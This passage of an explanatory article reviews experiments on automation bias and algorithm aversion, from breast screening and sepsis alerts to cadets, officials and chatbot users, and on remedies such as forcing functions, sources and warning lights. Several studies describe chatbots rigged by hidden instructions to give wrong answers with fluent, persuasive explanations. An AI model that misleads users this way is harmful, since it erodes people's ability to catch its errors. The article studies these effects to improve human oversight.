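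Trials with real patients better show whether AI advice helps more than it harms. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two people read each mammogram. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds with AI (1.55 per 1,000) than without it (1.76 per 1,000), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate should have been higher with AI if readers had often overlooked cancers because the AI did not mark them.

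Automation bias may still have occurred. The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, and the AI could have caused some misses while preventing more. The total matters most to a woman deciding whether to attend, but researchers studying how readers use the AI would still need to look at the cancers it failed to mark.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs from clinical practice that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. Some of the clinicians might have made the same mistake without the computer.

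Systems in use are not always highly accurate either. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual clinicians had little chance of discovering this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A hospital that assumed the program was nearly always right would have badly underestimated how often it gave staff wrong advice or failed to warn them.

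Long use may also change how well clinicians catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The patients may have been different in the two periods, and no other study has yet confirmed the decline. If the decline is real, an hour-long experiment would not detect it, and comparing doctors' work with AI to their work without it would make the AI look more helpful as their unaided work got worse.

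## Do officials, soldiers and chatbot users defer, or do they resist?

Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of Gaube's physicians by about the same amount whether they were told it came from a human expert or an AI. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result.

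Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report this as a lack of evidence for automation bias. Their test checks whether people defer more to a machine than to a human adviser. Participants in both groups may still have given the prediction more weight than it deserved. An official who does that will make the same mistakes whether the prediction comes from a program or a colleague, but the program may supply thousands of predictions a day.

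### Advice that fits a stereotype

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

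Many public bodies rely on an official to catch a program's mistakes. Selective adherence weakens this safeguard, but the effect can be hidden in an average. Suppose two officials each accept half of a program's wrong predictions. One accepts them at random, while the other accepts those about minority applicants and questions the rest, so all the errors he misses affect minority applicants.

The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but it did not find selective adherence either. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination, which is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal.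 Professional training could also explain the result, or the earlier finding among citizens could have been due to chance.

*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust an AI's recommendations if these confirm their professional judgement. Officials who accept only advice they already agree with will rarely abandon a right answer because of the AI, but they will also correct few of their wrong answers, and matching recommendations may make them more confident in those mistakes.

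### Cadets and unidentified aircraft

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the system's output.

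Two of them, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, had already studied how the public responds to military decision aids, in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomized whether its advice was right or wrong.

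Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they know.

In 2025 the team gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison group came from all nine countries, so it did not represent the American public. For the main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

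| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same error as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they seem to be calculated from all trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. The 236 cadets each had five easy trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice, which gives about 519 easy trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The AI was wrong in only about half of these. The 8.3% and 18.2% are better measures of how often people followed wrong advice, because they are estimates from a statistical model of the trials where the advice was wrong.

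The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to believe. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, the 229 rejections would be nearly 90% of those trials. But cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, so they had probably already chosen the right answer in most of these trials before they saw the advice. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, so they seem to have counted cadets who were right both before and after the advice as rejecting it. If so, the results don't show that either group rejected right advice more often than it followed wrong advice.

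The difference between cadets and the public is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets. But the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

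The difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. However, poor performance on the task makes people more willing to switch answers and also means their first answers are more often wrong, which leaves fewer right answers for wrong advice to change. These opposite effects on the measure could cancel out, which would make skill look less important than it is.

Like the Dutch participants, the cadets cared little whether the adviser was a machine, and changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. But they changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser seems sensible, but it also suggests that a false claim about testing could mislead them.

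### When rejecting the output takes work

Participants in the aircraft survey could reject advice by keeping their first answer. In much office work, a person who rejects a machine's output also has to replace it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports.

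For each of ten tables, workers judged whether a figure was correct. They were shown the figure as an AI's output, but the researchers had written it. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The analysis covered the remaining seven, of which four were wrong.

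Workers who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a model that accounted for workers' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to say "incorrect" in general, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Taib's breast-screening readers changed in a similar way, missing more cancers but raising fewer false alarms.

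Beck and colleagues explain the result as a cognitive shortcut, in which people accept a figure to save effort. Looking for the correct figure may also act as a check. A worker who suspects an error may search the table for a replacement, find the AI's number there and realise it was right. This would explain why people rejected fewer correct figures, but not why they accepted more wrong ones, so both explanations may be partly true.

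Many of the workers' errors had little to do with deference. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could find only by applying the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Since nobody did the task without an AI's figure, the experiment can't show how many mistakes the figures caused.

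Workers who disliked AI were more accurate than those who liked it. They rejected more correct figures, but they also accepted fewer wrong ones, which more than made up for it. Beck and colleagues see this as a reason to measure attitudes to AI when choosing people to review its output. But suspicion helped here because four out of seven figures were wrong. If only one in 100 were wrong, suspicious workers would have few errors to catch and many correct figures they might reject, so they could easily be less accurate than those who liked AI.

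### A chatbot made right or wrong by design

The chatbot experiments described so far used medical cases, which are hard to check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short puzzles that people can check with simple reasoning. The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question suggests a wrong answer that seems obvious. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

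Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. For most questions, they could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window on the same page. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or an obvious but wrong one, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they typed in their own answers.

In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, each person answered seven questions. A total of 238 people had access to a chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports 73.2% for the wrong answers, which is Shaw and Nave's figure for all three experiments combined.

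The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Participants without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. If those who consulted it would have done equally well alone, they would have got about 54 in every 100 wrong anyway, and the chatbot would account for only about 26 of the 80 errors. The overall fall in accuracy gives a similar estimate. Accuracy was 14 points lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong, but people consulted it on only about 53% of those questions, so accuracy probably fell by about 27 points where they did.

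That is still a large effect. People who might have been right 46% of the time were right at most 20% of the time after consulting a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, so they lost more than half of their right answers. In the eardrum experiment, doctors and students gave up 54% of their right answers. The estimate for the puzzles is rougher, because people may have turned to the chatbot mainly on questions they found hard.

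Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, against 65% in the group without it. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not clearly less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

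### Less time, and more to gain

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On one question without a chatbot, 33% of them were right, compared with 47% of those with no limit. But the limit did not clearly make people more deferential, since those with it followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers and those without it followed 75%. The people under time pressure seem to have reasoned worse in general, whether or not the chatbot had misled them.

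In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for every right answer. They also learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Their accuracy improved in every condition:

| Accuracy | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
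|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduced deference, and the rejection rates support this. But the table shows that wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the control group and about 19 points in the group with incentives and feedback. Both groups lost a little under a third of the right answers they would have given without the chatbot.

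Motivated people may have rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers mainly because they were less likely to make the same mistakes themselves. Their error rate without the chatbot was 22 percentage points lower than the control group's, and the rate at which they followed its wrong answers was lower by the same amount. The comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. Still, it suggests that people can follow fewer wrong answers without becoming less deferential.

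The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of their workers, without feedback, and it made no difference. Feedback may therefore explain most of the effect in the puzzle experiment, though a bonus that only one worker in ten can win is also a weaker incentive than payment for every right answer.

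### Is "cognitive surrender" anything new?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender". They add a third system to the common distinction in psychology between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System 3 is reasoning that takes place outside the brain, in an AI system. Surrender happens when a person adopts System 3's answer with little or no scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement.

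They describe surrender as a dependence in which the user stops deliberating altogether. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people choose to hand a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and stay in charge of the result. They also consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they say concerns specific errors of omission and commission.

Shaw and Nave distinguish what they call surrender from automation bias, but they define automation bias narrowly. Mosier and colleagues' definition covers a person who replaces their own reasoning with a chatbot's answer. If the term covers the tendency to defer as well as the errors that result, most of what Shaw and Nave call surrender is automation bias.

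Shaw and Nave's experiments also can't show that anybody stopped thinking. They counted every wrong chatbot answer that a participant followed as surrender. But a participant could have worked out an answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball question, checked it with the chatbot and got the same wrong answer. Manzey's team asked students what they had seen, but Shaw and Nave had no comparable record of people's reasoning.

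Their measure of offloading is even stranger, because it includes cases where someone rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and gave the right one. A person who does that has done the reasoning themselves, so it is unclear what they offloaded.

In Skitka's older experiment, the aid sent messages whether or not the students wanted them. People had to ask the chatbot for help, so deciding to ask was part of the deference. Unlike an engine alarm, the chatbot also gave reasons for its wrong answers and could attempt any question. These differences are good reasons to study chatbots separately, but they have more to do with the machine than with the kind of error people make.

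It is also unclear how many participants were unreasonable. They didn't know the chatbot was rigged to be wrong about half the time, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be a good strategy when the system is better than the person. By Fok and Weld's standard, following a normally reliable chatbot may have been appropriate even when it failed. But anyone who has an answer to the bat-and-ball question can check it with one addition, so the case for accepting it unchecked is weak.

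### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people resist machines comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In several of them, participants used information from business school students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the paid part of the experiment, some participants saw how accurate the model's predictions had been, some saw the accuracy of human predictions, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a person's.

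Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen a model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human. The model made mistakes, but it was more accurate than the people. Participants lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and it cost participants money.

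### Algorithm appreciation

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in experiments published in 2019. Their participants estimated quantities, such as a person's weight from a photograph, or made forecasts, such as how popular a song would become. They then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as Rosbach's team later did with pathologists. People moved further if they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

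This appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's, and it was also weaker among experts. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Unlike the West Point results, this is clear evidence that security professionals rejected useful advice.

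### When does each pattern appear?

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their names suggest. Most of Dietvorst's participants who turned against the model had watched it make mistakes, while Logg's generally had no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst also asked people to commit to one source for a whole series of forecasts, while Logg let them move part of the way towards a single piece of advice. People may take a program's estimate into account and still not want their bonus to depend on it.

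People probably become averse to automation only if they notice its mistakes. In Beck's experiment, workers who began with three wrong figures accepted later figures about as often as those who began with three right ones, but nobody told them which figures had been wrong. An early failure did make students more careful in the space capsule, where the readings showed the failure.

People who see a machine make mistakes don't always start rejecting its good advice along with the bad. When given feedback and incentives, Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed slightly more of its right ones, probably because they could check each answer by working through the puzzle. Nobody can check a forecast of a student's grades until the grades arrive, so a person who has seen the model fail can respond only by trusting all its forecasts less. No experiment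 cited here compares the two situations directly.

Whether people defer also depends on the alternative to the machine's advice. People with their own opinion, especially a professional one, tend to keep it, like the dermatologists who relied little on AI. When they have to choose between a human adviser and a machine, they are more likely to follow the machine. But this preference is not universal. In the experiments with teachers and aircraft, it made little difference whether people thought the advice came from a human or a machine.

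Some people in a group may defer while others resist, and an average can hide the difference. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or not at all, and their accuracy did not clearly depend on whether it was right. The other 315 consulted it more often and, when they had no time limit, answered 80% of the questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. A manager who knew only that staff consulted the chatbot on about half of the questions might conclude that everyone used it in moderation.

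## What reduces automation bias?

Some of Shaw and Nave's participants hardly used the chatbot, while others accepted most of its wrong answers. A remedy that makes everyone more suspicious could protect the heavy users from wrong answers but lead both groups to reject some right ones. Many experiments on remedies report only what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Teaching people about the errors

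Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, in which a second person made no difference, also tested instructions and an on-screen reminder. Skitka told all 144 students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. A third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and another third that they had to. The remaining crews also had to check, and were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on screen with every directive.

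| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus a lesson on the two errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Skitka concluded that the lesson worked, but the order to check and the "Verify" prompt did not. Scores varied widely within each group of about 32 crews, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be, but those crews differed in both the order to check and the lesson, so the order may have contributed.

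None of the instructions reduced omission errors. A 1998 conference abstract says training did, but this is probably a mistake. The full report to NASA gives the figures for commission errors, and the journal version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also says that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

The lesson may have helped with only one kind of error because a wrong directive gives people something to check at a particular moment. When the aid misses a problem, nothing prompts them to look, so they have to keep watching the gauges while they work the joystick. The "Verify" prompt could not prevent omission errors because it appeared only when the aid announced something. It also appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help people tell which ones to doubt.

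Skitka did not report whether the lesson made crews ignore more of the correct directives. The lesson probably did little harm here, because crews could confirm a correct directive by glancing at the gauges. A doctor who has learned to distrust a chatbot but has no quick way to check its advice could easily reject good advice along with bad.

People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from hearing about a failure. In the second space-capsule experiment, students who had seen the aid fail at the start rarely followed the wrong diagnosis it gave later.

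### Making people answer for the result

In another experiment published in 2000, the same three researchers told some students they would have to account for their performance. Those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

This could help explain why demands for accountability made no difference to Mosier's pilots, although the pilots who felt accountable checked more. The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people have to answer for. A student who expects questions about her joystick work has a good reason to leave the gauges to the aid. A radiologist whose manager counts only how many scans she reads per day has a similar reason to accept the AI's answer. If she also expects more blame for overruling the AI than for following it,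 accountability could make her defer to it more.

Money can also make people more careful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 114 people solve large mazes with an AI that suggested which exit to take. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions in the 50-cent half. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers also followed fewer wrong answers when they had incentives, but they were given feedback too.

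### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also add features that make people think before they accept an output, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

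Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covered 199 people, some of whom worked without AI for part of the session. These are the shares of answers that named the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
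| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. This smaller drop roughly offset the improvement because it applied to three times as many questions.

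A drop of five points could be due to chance. If it is real, the same forcing functions would do harm with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of the questions and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the forcing functions would lower overall accuracy by about four points.

The three forcing functions also did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait. Participants rated them as more complex than seeing the advice immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were only slightly lower.

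The results differed between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't. Among those who enjoy it, the forcing functions cut the share of wrong advice followed from 77% to 57%, but they also trusted and liked the system less. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance, and their trust and liking did not clearly change. So the people who benefited most may also be the most likely to switch the forcing functions off.

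People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can notice when it disagrees with them, but they may also become defensive about their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI. The surer they were of their own answer, the less often they adopted the AI's, even after adjusting for whether either answer was right. Relying on confidence in this way protects people from wrong advice only if they tend to be surest when they are right.

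People also still follow a lot of wrong advice after answering first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo and colleagues had about 400 online workers answer questions from a law school admission test, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. Half of the advice was wrong. One group saw plain advice with an explanation, and the other three saw altered versions. The table covers only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice:

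| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting uncertain words and leaving the answer implicit reduced over-reliance most. People also seemed to reject more correct advice, though that increase could be due to chance. The reminder, a fixed sentence at the end of every answer, was the simplest change and the only one that reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of correct advice. None of the changes clearly made people's final answers more accurate.

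The reminder's success is surprising, given that Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect. Bo's participants saw the reminder on only a few questions, while Skitka's students saw their prompt repeatedly for more than half an hour. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as they do with false alarms. The reminder also produced no clear improvement in a second task, in which people estimated how many objects were in a picture.

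In that task, the advice with an implied answer left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work out the AI's estimate themselves. They moved towards good advice in only 67% of cases, compared with 91% when the advice was plain. Many probably decided the arithmetic was not worth the effort.

### Asking questions about the AI's work

Chatbots now often present a plan before they carry out a long task, which gives the user another chance to catch a mistake. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking users questions about such plans, in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen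 if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group was asked no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes to the plan accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that some questions work better than others, but not that any of them work better than asking no question.

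Even the ranking is uncertain, because the people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but the least accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for personal differences. Such a complete reversal suggests that the model may have been coded wrongly, but the result is hard to rely on until someone explains it. The researchers found no clear increase in the rejection of good drafts. Users found the questions about changes more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers might pick the worse one.

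According to the research summary in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), forcing functions and similar measures reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. Most of these results fit that summary, but the reminder on the law school questions is a partial exception.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Many designers hope that an AI's explanation will expose its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this in an experiment that included the law school questions Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants answered these questions or judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive. They saw an AI's recommendation and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation for its answer.

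On the law questions and the beer reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people did no better with explanations than with the confidence score alone. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

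They also tried a version that gave arguments for the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the AI's uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person can then find the right one, which was often difficult on the law questions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answers easy enough to check. In their first experiment, 340 people solved mazes with an AI that was wrong on a fifth of them. Half saw only the exit the AI chose, while the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

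The highlighted route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, which people could solve without much trouble. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the route followed fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, so they can't have rejected many more correct suggestions. Checking a suggestion took less time and effort with the route because they could trace a line instead of searching the whole maze.

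Writing out the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") helped no more than giving no explanation. When the researchers made the line turn blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense, since people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

By contrast, explanations from chatbots don't reliably expose a wrong answer, because a chatbot can support a false claim with a fluent argument that has no visible gap. Checking the argument may require as much knowledge as answering the question without help. A link to a good source can make checking easier.

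Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The participants saw answers from an invented chatbot, which was right on half of the questions. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table estimates how accurate people would be with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, if they behaved in the same way:

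| The answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy, chatbot right 50% | Accuracy, chatbot right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they are the better remedy for automation bias. But with the more accurate chatbot, people would get more questions right with an explanation alone than with sources alone, even though the explanation leads them to accept the largest number of wrong answers. People would do equally well with either if the chatbot were right about 75% of the time.

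These figures come from questions the researchers chose because people found them hard, and the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. People might also behave differently with a chatbot that was rarely wrong. Still, the example shows why a company could reasonably choose a design that increases over-reliance if most of the advice is good and mistakes do little harm.

Sources also can't help much if people don't open them. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had clicked, 24% if they had ignored the links and just under 20% if there were no links. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every link a chatbot provides.

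People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (70%) than when they were consistent (83%). Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. This might make checking easier, but it wouldn't help with false explanations that are consistent.

Explanations may be more useful against under-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how tutors and online workers used AI suggestions when making decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning reduced the errors people made when the AI was right, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect. Tutors rejected more correct advice than online workers did when they saw only the AI's label or the highlighting, but not when they saw the written reasoning alone. People with professional knowledge may want a reason before they give up their own view.

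### A warning light from other AI models

People given an explanation must still decide which answers to check closely, and a signal that some answers are less reliable could help them choose. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, while visual explanations produced no significant improvement. The weakness of a confidence score is that an AI can be confident and wrong.

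In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues took the signal from other models. The 72 participants had AI training, like the physicians in the team's earlier chatbot trial. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the extra signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

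The trial's main question, according to a copy of its registration on the website Syfrah, was whether the signals reduce uncritical acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The 7.6-point gain can't fully answer this because it combines cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the signals improved reasoning on those cases by about 15 points. But some of it could have come from physicians trusting good advice more after seeing a green light. Physicians could also have lost points by rejecting good advice under a red light, which would make the gain on the wrong advice even larger. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

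It is also unclear whether the physicians became less deferential or deferred to the light instead. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the light turns red for 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. A doctor who works through every red case herself has to examine only 170 cases. But if she rejects every red answer without looking, she discards 90 correct ones. If she accepts every green answer, she makes 20 omission errors, which she might have been more likely to catch without the light.

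The light may also work less well on a chatbot's natural mistakes than on planted ones. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for other models to make the same mistakes. But models learn from similar material, so all four may make the same mistake about a rare disease. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed in a similar way, because the two estimates it compared came from the same source.

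A second machine can be worth having even if people defer to it, as long as it catches enough errors and raises few false alarms. To test whether it makes people think, researchers could include cases where the light is green but the advice is wrong, and others where it is red but the advice is right. Physicians who used the light only to decide where to look would do much better on these cases than those who obeyed it.

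### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

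These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and border control.

Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail, had just learned about automation bias and had instruments that were always right, yet they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Their lesson on the bias probably did prevent some errors. Wrong advice also misled the physicians in the first chatbot trial, despite their training. Someone who oversees 200 recommendations a day can know about automation bias and still have no quick way to tell which one is wrong.

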